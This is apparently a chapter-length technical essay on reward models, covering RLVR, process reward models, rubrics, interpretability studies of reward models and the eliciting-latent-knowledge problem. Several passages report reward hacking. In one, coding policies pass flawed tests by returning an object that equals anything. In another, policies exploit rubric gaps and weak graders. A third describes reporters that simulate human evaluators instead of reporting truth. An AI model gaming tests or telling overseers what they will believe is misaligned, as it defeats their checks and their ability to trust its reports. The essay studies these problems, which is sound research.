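Developers often use a check directly as the reward, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes a common approach that uses checks where known answers exist and a learned preference model for open-ended tasks. When a check supplies the reward, there is no learned score, so the question of what a reward model tracks doesn't arise, but the policy can still exploit the check.

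The question arises again when a developer trains a network on the results of checks, for example to score answers to new problems without reference answers. An *outcome reward model* learns from one label for the whole solution, while a *process reward model* learns from a label for each step.

Labels for individual steps matter because a wrong method can produce a right answer. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, so the solution passes a check of the final answer, but the step is invalid. A good process reward model would give that step a low score.

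Step labels are harder to get. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people marked the steps of maths solutions as good, neutral or bad, so those labels are still rater judgments. Math-Shepherd, another dataset, avoids raters by cutting a solution off after each step, having a language model finish it several times, and recording how often the final answer is right. This measures how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Once the sixes are gone and the solution reads 1/4, nearly every continuation will end correctly, so the bad step gets a high score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction.

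Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, found a source of exact step labels in planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks. A formal description lists the starting position, the goal and what each action requires, and a planning program finds a shortest solution. The label for each action then follows from a rule:

- 0 if the action is impossible in the current position
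- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if the best plan from there has to return to an earlier position
- 0.75 if it is valid but not part of any shortest plan
- 1 if it is part of a shortest plan

The researchers translated about a million such steps into ordinary sentences. No rater or AI judge assessed any of them.

### Passing the test and being right

An outcome reward model can be trained to give a probability q that an output passes a correctness check. Its loss is −ln q if the output passed and −ln(1 − q) if it failed. With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when q equals the true chance of passing. This is the same as the earlier result about approval, with passing the check in place of approval.

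Suppose a developer tests programs that determine whether a year is a leap year, using 2000, 2023 and 2024 as the test cases. Program X answers yes if the year is divisible by four. Program Y answers yes if the year is divisible by four but not by 100. Both are wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Over any 400 years, X makes three mistakes and Y makes one. But the only century year in the tests is 2000, which X gets right and Y gets wrong, so X is labelled correct and Y incorrect even though X makes more mistakes.

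This is a conflict case with tests in place of raters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accordingly groups checks with human and AI judgments as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. But tests and raters are wrong in different ways. A comment claiming that X handles every century year might persuade a rater, but it doesn't affect the tests. A developer who notices the gap can also add 1900 to the tests and relabel every program with almost no effort.

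A reward model trained on test results predicts the outcome from reading the program, without running the tests, so it could still learn that programs with confident comments usually pass. Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the datasets in *RightDiff* (2026), guards against this. It contains working programs with bugs inserted, each paired with a corrected version. Giveaways such as comments about the error were removed so that a reward model can't identify the better program by its style.

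If nearly all the programs that pass the tests are correct, the labels fit correctness and passing about equally well, so something other than the loss has to determine which of them the network learns. The network might work out what the program does. Or it might learn that test writers tend to forget century years and predict that X will pass despite mishandling them, much as a reward model might simulate a rater.

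A formal proof can cover every input, while tests cover only some. But someone could prove that a leap-year program answers yes for exactly the years divisible by four. The proof would be valid, and the program would still be wrong about 1900, because the theorem uses the wrong rule for leap years. A proof checker can verify that the proof establishes the stated theorem, but a person has to decide whether that theorem is the one they wanted.

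A proof can still establish a great deal, such as that a program never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But that doesn't show whether the program is useful. A proof also can't show that a condolence letter is kind, because nobody has formally stated what makes one kind.

### Do checked labels improve judgment elsewhere?

Checked labels would matter far more if training on them also made a reward model better at judging unchecked answers. Pisano and Navigli offer the best evidence that it can. They trained process reward models on existing maths data, with and without the planning steps, and tested whether the models could find the first mistake in a solution. The score, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The last column averages the scores for biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

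| Model and original step labels | Planning steps added? | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human labels | No | 60.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, human labels | Yes | 62.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama, human labels | No | 46.9 | 25.9 |
| Llama, human labels | Yes | 49.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, labels from continuations | No | 30.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen, labels from continuations | Yes | 44.0 | 18.4 |

For the models trained on human labels, the gains were larger outside mathematics, even though the added data contained no biology or medicine. After reading 100 cases, Pisano and Navigli suggest that planning problems teach a model to check whether a step's preconditions hold, since the improved models were better at catching unjustified assumptions. But the main comparison adds a million steps without testing an equal amount of other data, so some of the gain could come from extra training. The scores outside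 mathematics also remain low. Because all these subjects have right answers, the experiment shows transfer only between factual fields and doesn't test transfer to matters of taste.

Other evidence from technical subjects supports the same conclusion. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that process reward models trained on mathematics were about as good at selecting programs as those trained on code. Step labels are harder to extend to law or economics because there is usually no program to check them. *VersaPRM* (2025) covers such subjects, but Pisano and Navigli point out that a language model judged its steps.

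In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to reason in writing before choosing between two answers. In 5,000 of the training pairs, the rejected answer to a maths problem didn't match the known result. In the other 17,000, which came from ordinary chat, the rejected answer was a reply to an altered version of the user's request. Each label therefore came from how the researchers built the pair, without any rater. The larger judge, based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where benchmarks determine the correct answer, and from 65.9% to 66.3% on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

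One would expect this pattern if training had moved the judge towards correctness but not towards approval. Accuracy rose most in mathematics (73.1% to 86.0%), but also on code (59.6% to 66.0%) and difficult science questions (61.2% to 65.9%). The smaller judge fits this explanation less well, because it improved by about four points on both correctness and human votes. Whitehouse and colleagues also don't report results from training without the maths pairs, so the chat pairs or the practice in reasoning may explain much of the improvement.

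*URPO* (2025) used one model as both policy and judge, and varied the mix of preference data and checkable reasoning problems in its training. With equal parts of each, the model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for a separate generative reward model trained on preferences. The difference is small, and the two models also differed in how they were trained.

Labels checked for correctness don't seem to be enough on their own to free a reward model from approval. For Skywork, Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of many public datasets. On a general test of correctness, the model trained on Code-Preference-Pairs (code with and without bugs) scored 57.3% and one trained on right and wrong maths steps scored 58.2%, while one trained on a large set of Chatbot Arena votes scored 60.3%. On RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers in an attractive style, the model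 trained on votes did worst, with 58.4%, against 64.9% for the code model and 67.5% for the maths model. Labels based on correctness may teach a reward model to resist style, although RM-Bench's own maths and code questions may also favour those two datasets. The datasets differ in size and subject, so this evidence is only suggestive.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a plausible reason why transfer might stop at matters of taste. When the criterion is obvious, as in mathematics, a judge mainly has to apply it carefully, and training on right and wrong verdicts improves that. In a conversation, the judge first has to decide which criteria matter, and a bare verdict gives little guidance on that.

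### Evidence from trained policies

More studies have looked at how training transfers in policies than in reward models. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts in each run, varying only the prompts and the reward between runs. The reward model, one of the Skywork models, had no access to reference answers. The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved on MATH500 and the percentage of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, a chat test in which an AI judge compares answers.

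| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths, answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Half maths with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 |

Training with the reward model improved performance on MATH500 nearly as much as training with the checker, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may encode aspects of correctness. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, training on maths prompts with the checker added 2.6 points, while training with the reward model added 0.1. The reward model may therefore be less able to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on harder problems.

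However, these results are weak evidence about what the reward model tracks. Training on chat prompts improved mathematics just as much, so the training may mostly have brought out an ability the policy already had. Other researchers have found large gains from spurious rewards. The checker's poor result on chat is also ambiguous, because AlpacaEval measures an AI judge's approval. A second judge gave lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained policy well ahead.

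### Rubrics

For questions without a single right answer, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model decides whether the output meets it. The reward is

R = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad features avoided) / total weight

Suppose a user asks why they are always tired. The rubric gives 3 points for mentioning anaemia, 2 for recommending a blood test and 1 for asking about sleep. An answer that does the first two gets 5/6, or 0.83. If it also recommends a dangerous dose of iron, it still gets 0.83, because no criterion covers the dose.

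*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends drawing the criteria from experts, including criteria for common mistakes, and giving facts more weight than style. It is also much easier to decide whether an answer mentions anaemia than whether it is good. But the grader is still an AI judge, and people or models chose the criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes rubric rewards in medicine as still grounded in human standards.

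Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished grader errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a policy on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger AI models check the credits it earned. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical errors included crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

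Using a stronger grader didn't make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. The missing criteria left the same kind of gap as the missing test for 1900. The verdicts without the rubric are also AI approval, so they don't establish by themselves that the answers got worse, but incorrect claims, which were counted separately, also increased as training went on.

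*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Those results concern the policy, so they don't settle whether a reward model's judgment carries over from closed problems to open ones.

### Checked answers as anchors

Checks can still help a developer who mainly cares about answers that can't be checked. If raters judge a set of maths solutions with known answers, the developer can see how often they choose wrongly and what misleads them, such as length or a confident tone. The developer can then use these results to interpret the raters' other judgments. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses checks similarly. It fits an AI judge's rubric to outcomes that a program has verified, so that the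 judge gives less undeserved credit.

Simply mixing checked labels with human ones does not strongly push a reward model to apply the correction in subjects without checks. Suppose that in both mathematics and medicine, 70% of raters prefer a well-written wrong answer to a plain right one, and the developer replaces only the mathematics labels with the results of checks. The loss is then lowest when the model scores the right answer far above the wrong one in mathematics but still scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher in medicine. A network can easily distinguish the two subjects, so with enough data it would learn a different standard for each. The correction could carry over to medicine if a single standard were simpler to learn, or if the medical data contained few pairs that raters got wrong.

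The developer could also give less weight to raters' judgments of medical answers that resemble the mathematical answers that misled them. This assumes that the same features mislead raters in both subjects, which the developer could test on a small set of medical questions with known answers.

To find out whether correcting maths labels also helps a reward model avoid raters' mistakes in medicine, researchers could train two reward models on the same human comparisons, replacing the maths labels with checked ones for only one of them. They would then test both on medical pairs where most raters chose the wrong answer. A higher average score on all medical pairs wouldn't show this, because the improvement might come entirely from pairs the raters judged correctly.

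## What has been found inside reward models?

Two reward models can give the Curie pair the same scores for different reasons, and telling them apart would require examining their internals. The scores of a rater simulation would depend on information inside the network about what raters know and notice, while those of a biased quality estimate would depend partly on whether the answer is right. Or the scores might depend only on *surface correlates* of good answers, such as length, tone and formatting. Most of what researchers have found inside reward models so far fits more than one of these explanations.

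### Splitting a score into parts

In a reward model with a scalar head, the last step of the computation is

r = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the text, w the weights of the head and b a constant. (This is the earlier formula with the constant written out.) The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The simple rule from earlier, with 1.85 points for graceful prose and 1 for correctness, is a case where h has only two numbers, and we can see at once where the gap of 0.85 on the Curie pair comes from.

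A real h has thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely stands for anything recognisable. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. The head's weights w also form a direction, called the *reward direction*. A change in h affects the score only to the extent that it moves h along w. A network could therefore store the fact that an answer is wrong in a direction at right angles to w, where it would have no effect on the score.

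*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that splits the score further. In the networks that reward models use, h is a running total. Each layer adds one contribution from an *attention block*, which moves information between positions in the text, and one from a *feed-forward block*, which processes it at a single position. Apart from a final rescaling, multiplying each contribution by w gives that block's share of the reward, and the shares add up to the score. If one block adds 0.6 more to the graceful answer's score than to the plain one's, it accounts for 0.6 of the 0.85 gap.

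### Where a preference takes shape

Nadaf examined two open 32-layer reward models. One was an early Skywork model with an ordinary scalar head. The other, ArmoRM, scores 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions as w. Nadaf ran each model on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

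At every layer, Nadaf multiplied the running total by w, as if the network had stopped there. He then found the first layer where the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs reached half its final size. The table gives this point as a fraction of the network's depth, with the standard deviation across pairs.

| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
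| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

The depths at which these preferences form are compatible with all three accounts. Length is easier to detect than a wrong date, so if scores depended on assessing correctness, one might expect preferences about correctness to form in later layers than preferences about verbosity. Neither model shows this order. But the measurement only detects information that already lies along w. A network could compute in layer 10 that a date is wrong and store the result in another direction until a late layer rotated it towards w.

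The final gap was smallest on the correctness pairs in both models. In Skywork it averaged 4.5 points on those pairs, compared with 9.4 on the safety pairs. A rater simulation would produce this pattern if raters disagree about correctness more often than about safety. A quality estimate with uncertainty about which answer is right would also produce it.

Nadaf also compared which blocks contributed most to each kind of preference. In Skywork, any two kinds shared at least nine of their ten largest contributors, so by this measure the model has no obvious set of blocks that handles only correctness. In ArmoRM, any two kinds shared between six and eight.

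### Contributing to a score and causing it

Removing a block can change the reward by more or less than that block's share, because later blocks use its output. *Activation patching* tests a block's effect directly. The researcher runs the network on the preferred output, replaces one block's activity with its activity on the rejected output, and records how much the reward changes.

Nadaf patched each of the 64 blocks and ranked them by how much the score changed. If blocks with larger shares also had larger effects, this ranking would resemble the ranking by share, and the correlation between the two would be close to 1. The correlation averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last layer's feed-forward block had the largest share, 5.60 points, but patching it barely changed the score. Patching the first layer's feed-forward block changed the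 score by 30.31 points.

Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate for the loss of a late block, while nothing can repair damage done at the start. This can't be the full explanation for the last layer's feed-forward block, since no block comes after it. That block may add about the same amount to both outputs' scores, in which case swapping one contribution for the other would make little difference.

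These correlations are averages over only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, because patching each pair takes about half an hour. They ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. The results show that a block's share can mislead, but not how the two measures relate in general.

On the one correctness pair tested in Skywork, attention blocks in layers 9, 11 and 14 had the largest effects, each moving the score by 13 to 16 points. These blocks might have been combining facts from the question and answer, as a quality estimate would require, or they might equally have been collecting information about style. Finding out would require changing the fact and the style separately.

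Nadaf also looked for directions in Skywork's internal state that correspond to particular qualities, by contrasting outputs that had more or less of each. Adding a unit of the "agreement" direction raised the reward by about 1.0, and a unit of "verbosity" raised it by 0.9, as one would expect if surface correlates drove the score. But "confidence" and "hedging", which are near opposites, also raised it, by 0.77 and 0.71. The directions probably share some more general property, so the labels should be treated with caution. Nadaf tested six qualities this way, and correctness was not among them. In a separate test on two pairs, Skywork strongly penalised sycophantic answers, which is hard to explain if it simply rewards agreement.

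### What a probe can read

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe works on new examples, the activations carry information about that property. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark with one probe each for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

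The correctness probe was trained on about 13,000 answers and tested on 1,038 others. On one of the best eight-billion-parameter reward models, it classified 72.6% of the test answers correctly. Always guessing "correct" would have scored about 60% if the test set had the same share of correct answers as the training set. The harmlessness probe reached 90.9% accuracy on the same model.

The comparison with the Llama chat model of the same size is less impressive, because a probe on that model reached 69.4% for correctness, only 3.2 points lower. Huo and colleagues describe their comparison models in one place as chat models and in another as models trained on preference data, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from reward training. Either way, much of the information the probe used may have been in the model before reward training.

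Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, found something similar in policies. They trained probes to tell preferred from rejected answers in three small chat models, before and after further training with six methods. The probes already worked before that training, and two of the methods made the preference harder to detect in two of the models. A probe can therefore succeed without detecting anything that preference training added.

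A more basic limitation of MRMBench is that its correctness labels come from ratings in a public dataset, where the top two of five scores count as correct. If the raters missed the wrong date in the graceful Curie answer, the answer would be labeled "correct", and a probe that predicted that label would count as accurate. A simulation of the raters would contain the information needed to predict these labels. So would a biased estimate of quality, and so might a network that detected only a confident tone, if confident answers tend to get high correctness ratings.

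Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each one to train a policy. For each quality, the probe's accuracy on the reward model correlated above 0.8 with how often the policy's answers won on that quality. This suggests that the probed information matters for what policies learn, but it doesn't show that the reward depends on that information, because a larger dataset could improve the probe's accuracy and the policy independently.

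### Features with names

Researchers have to choose what a probe looks for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces its own list of candidates. It is a small network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, or *feature*, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. A person or, more often, a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. When the dictionary decomposes the same h that the head takes as input, feature i adds fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the reward, so the score is a sum of contributions from labeled features.

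In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a sum into the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, cuts a Llama model off halfway and puts the scalar head directly on the features. The version built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a full-sized Skywork model, so restricting it to features didn't make it less accurate overall.

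The features that Zhang and colleagues display have sensible weights. One that responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication raises the reward, while one that responds to advice on hacking or credit card theft lowers it. Another raises the reward for calculations and programming. The texts that activate it include boxed final answers and the conclusion that "the answer is B". From these examples, it seems to detect whether a text looks like mathematics, regardless of whether the mathematics is good. A reward model that relied on surface correlates would have this kind of feature. A model that estimated quality might have it too, but would also need a feature that responded differently to right and wrong solutions.

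Zhang and colleagues tested one safety feature by changing its weight. Scores rose for safe answers to dangerous prompts and hardly changed for other answers. This is causal evidence that the feature affects the reward, but the selectivity is partly built into the test, because changing a feature's weight has no effect when the feature is inactive. The result doesn't distinguish between the three accounts, because dangerous advice is bad, raters disapprove of it, and it has a recognisable vocabulary.

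In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons, then applied a sparse autoencoder to them. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected outputs, and had GPT-4o rate how closely each was related to safety. They kept 32 of the 16,384 features. The top one responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

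To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs in which the chosen output was most clearly the safer one. They reversed the labels on the top 5% and trained a new reward model. It scored 71.8 on RewardBench's safety questions, down from 92.3, and 91.3 on ordinary chat, up slightly from 89.4. Reversing a random 5% instead gave a safety score of 92.8. The features therefore identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. Systematic errors also did much more damage than the same number of random ones. This would be expected of any learner that follows patterns in its labels, whether it simulates raters or judges outputs with distorted weights.

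### A feature for untrue remarks

Safety features provide little evidence about correctness. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It looks for features in an unmodified chat model, Gemma-2-9B, that are active more often on true answers than on false ones, or the reverse. The roughly 2,500 pairs of true and false answers came from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. About 1,000 pairs were used for training, and half of the total were kept for testing. The ten most distinctive features included one that an online catalogue describes as "WRONG, untrue remarks", and others related to negation or disagreement and to joking or fooling.

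They then trained a small reward head on 256 of the directions they had found, and it picked the true answer in 93.6% of test pairs. The labels came from the dataset's answer key rather than from people's choices between outputs, and the false answers are ones that many people believe. A language model evidently contains information that separates truth from popular error before anyone trains it as a reward model. Reward training could draw on that information to form an estimate of quality, even if the estimate is biased.

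It is less clear that the named feature explains the head's performance. When Liu and colleagues used random directions instead, the head still reached 90.7%, so the useful information seems to be spread widely through the network. The head may also benefit from differences in style. The right response to a question based on a myth is often a denial, which a feature for negation could detect without any information about the myth. Most importantly, the head learned from correct labels. A head that learned from raters who believed the misconceptions might give the same information no weight or negative weight.

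### Explanations that survive an edit

Researchers can also test an explanation of a reward model's score by changing the output and checking whether the score moves as the explanation predicts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as breaking a process into steps. A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls.

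When GPT-4o wrote the explanations for one reward model, 35.6% passed both tests. After He and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the results of such edits, 48.4% of its explanations passed. More than half still failed, so an explanation that sounds right to a reader is weak evidence of what determines a score.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers extracted six preferences that seemed unrelated to real quality, including padding, polished language, assertive wording, and repeating the user's details back to them. An account based on surface correlates predicts all of these. So does rater simulation if raters like such things, but no one asked the raters whether they do. The method edits text and reads scores, so it can't show which internal computation connects the text to the score.

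He and colleagues also trained the reward model further on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these traits. Its accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. On the difficult pairs in JudgeBench, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.2%. If the model had been tracking correctness well beneath its surface preferences, its accuracy on those pairs might have risen.

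### Truth and expected reward side by side

The clearest evidence that a network can still represent the right answer when training favours a different one comes from models that are not reward models. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. Probes on the middle layers could usually read the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

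This resembles rater simulation because the model had learned to answer as a particular person would. But the prompt told it which person's answers to give. A reward model trained on one pool of raters gets no such cue, and nothing in its training separates what those raters would say from what is true, so it might learn a single blend of the two.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied policies that had no cue of this kind. They trained coding models on programming problems, with a flawed set of tests as the reward. One loophole was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything the tests compare it with. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on a complete set not used in training peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

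At several stages of training, the researchers showed the model the same collection of programs, some honest, some that exploited a loophole and some that failed. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used, if any. Two AI judges scored the replies. For each question, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations before high-scoring replies and subtracted the average before low-scoring ones. The difference gave them a direction for the model's ability to answer that question.

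The model learned to assess correctness first, then to predict the tests, then to reason about loopholes, all before cheating became common. In one example, it at first treated its trick as a proper solution. By step 140 it wrote that the trick did not sort the list but would still pass the tests. When Beigi and colleagues removed the three directions from the model's activations, it cheated less and wrote code about as well as before.

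The labels came from the model's own replies, so the directions may partly reflect how it was about to discuss a program rather than what it had concluded. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can learn to predict its evaluator separately from correctness and use that prediction. A reward model that simulated raters would do the same, with a rater in place of the tests. A reward model that made a biased estimate of quality wouldn't need a separate prediction of the rater, and one that relied on surface correlates wouldn't need to represent quality or the rater.

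The result may not carry over to reward models. A policy can get a higher reward by finding outputs its evaluator misjudges, so it benefits from representing the evaluator's verdict separately from the truth. A reward model only has to produce a single score that fits the raters' choices, and it can often do that without representing the raters at all. If a reward model did simulate the raters, we would expect it to have a direction for whether they would accept an answer, separate from any direction for whether the answer is right. None of the reward-model studies described here tested for such a direction.

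## Which findings about a reward model's internals would settle the question?

Researchers would need to change the information inside a reward model about whether an answer is correct, without changing its prediction of the raters' verdict, and see whether the score changes. They would then need to change the prediction without changing the information about correctness. Scores alone can't settle the question because of a more general problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get an AI system to report what it has inferred about things people can't check.

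### The translator and the simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plans whose predicted video looks good. Under some plans, a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera. The video then looks fine, although the AI could only have predicted it by taking the fake picture into account. So the developers train a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

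The developers want a *direct translator*, a reporter that puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two resemble the intended and instrumental policies described earlier. Both reporters have the same loss if the training labels contain no mistakes, and any mistakes give the simulator a lower loss than the translator.

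Better training data doesn't fully solve this. Someone could tamper with the camera and then label the video correctly, even though an ordinary viewer would be fooled. Training on such labels penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates someone who checks for every trick people know about. The second reporter would still miss a trick no human understands. Christiano and colleagues think developers need to use something beyond the reporter's answers, such as how it computes them.

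Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two results about systems that answer optimally by their evaluator's standard, even on new kinds of question. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such system simulates the evaluator. Even if all the training labels are correct and the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favour one optimal system over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. Real reward models aren't optimal, and pretraining favours some solutions over others, so we can't infer from the theorems what a particular reward model has learned.

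### Two questions and two answers

A reward model that simulates its raters corresponds to the human simulator. One that estimates quality with a bias is more like a faulty translator, and one that relies only on surface correlates is neither.

The Curie pair is a poor test of these hypotheses because its answers differ in prose and length as well as correctness. A better test independently varies whether an answer is correct and whether it looks correct to the raters. Suppose the raters judge answers from memory, and most of them wrongly think the capital of Australia is Sydney, not Canberra. Nearly all of them know that Sydney hosted the 2000 Olympics. These two questions, each answered once with "Sydney" and once with "Canberra", cover all four combinations. The rewards in this table are invented.

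| Question | Answer | Correct? | Looks correct to most raters? | Invented reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city hosted the 2000 Olympics? | Sydney | Yes | Yes | 3.0 |
| Which city hosted the 2000 Olympics? | Canberra | No | No | 0.6 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | No | Yes | 2.2 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Yes | No | 1.4 |

Only the gaps between answers to the same question matter, because training never compares answers to different questions. Sydney leads by 2.4 on the Olympics question and by 0.8 on the capital question.

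A rater simulation could produce both gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gaps mean that 92% of raters choose Sydney for the Olympics and 69% choose it for the capital. A biased quality estimate could produce the same gaps by adding 0.8 for a correct answer and 1.6 for a famous city. Sydney would then lead by 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 on the Olympics question, where it is correct, and by 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 on the capital question, where it is wrong.

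A reward model that simply gave higher scores to famous names would put Sydney ahead by the same amount on both questions, so the table rules out that surface correlate. But "Sydney" and "Olympics" often appear together in text, so a reward model that gave higher scores to words that often occur together could produce the difference without any information about which city hosted the games.

All three hypotheses fit these scores, even though one of the questions is a conflict case. Testing more questions would help, because a rater simulation's score gaps should follow how the raters actually split on each one. But a quality estimate with enough biases could follow those splits too.

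### Changing one thing at a time

The next step is to intervene inside the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes the general method, *causal abstraction*, as checking whether changes to a network's internal states have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers usually make these changes by activation patching.

For this test, they would collect hundreds of answers of each of the four kinds and record the reward model's internal state on each answer. Let h₁₀ be the average state for answers that are correct (1) but look wrong (0), and name the other three averages the same way. Two directions follow:

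"is correct" = ½ [(h₁₁ − h₀₁) + (h₁₀ − h₀₀)]

"a rater would think it correct" = ½ [(h₁₁ − h₁₀) + (h₀₁ − h₀₀)]

Each direction averages over the other property, so it should not pick up that property by accident. Without that balance, it is easy to find the wrong property. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* criticises earlier work that looked for the source of sycophancy by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones. The parts of the network found that way probably respond to truth, not to the fact that someone holds an opinion.

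The researchers then run the reward model on both answers about the capital and swap their values along the "is correct" direction, leaving the rater direction unchanged. The network now represents Sydney as the correct answer, but its prediction of the raters' verdict hasn't changed. Next they undo this swap and swap the values along the rater direction instead. The table shows how far Sydney would lead Canberra under each hypothesis, using the invented rewards from before.

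| Swap | Rater simulation | Biased quality estimate | Surface correlates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Is correct" | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| "A rater would think it correct" | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The quality estimate now gives Sydney the 0.8 for correctness as well as the 1.6 for fame. The rater simulation now predicts that 69% of raters would choose Canberra, so it puts Canberra ahead. If the score depends only on surface correlates, neither swap changes it, even if the network contains both kinds of information. To confirm that hypothesis, the researchers would have to show that rewording an answer moves its score whether or not the answer is right.

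### Telling the model who the rater is

A second test, which doesn't require access to the network's internals, is to add a sentence about the rater to the prompt and see whether the scores change. Suppose the added sentence describes the rater as a geography teacher, and 95% of geography teachers would choose Canberra. A rater simulation that used this information would put Canberra ahead by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A biased quality estimate contains no model of the rater, so it would leave Sydney 0.8 ahead.

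Some language models can use such information. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short stories in which two characters each paint a cup a different colour and an observer sees only one of them do it. The models then completed a sentence about what colour the observer thinks the cup is. When the researchers changed which painter the observer saw, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters changed its answer in 99% of cases. Three models with about three billion parameters couldn't do the task reliably, so a small reward model may not be able to simulate its raters in this way.

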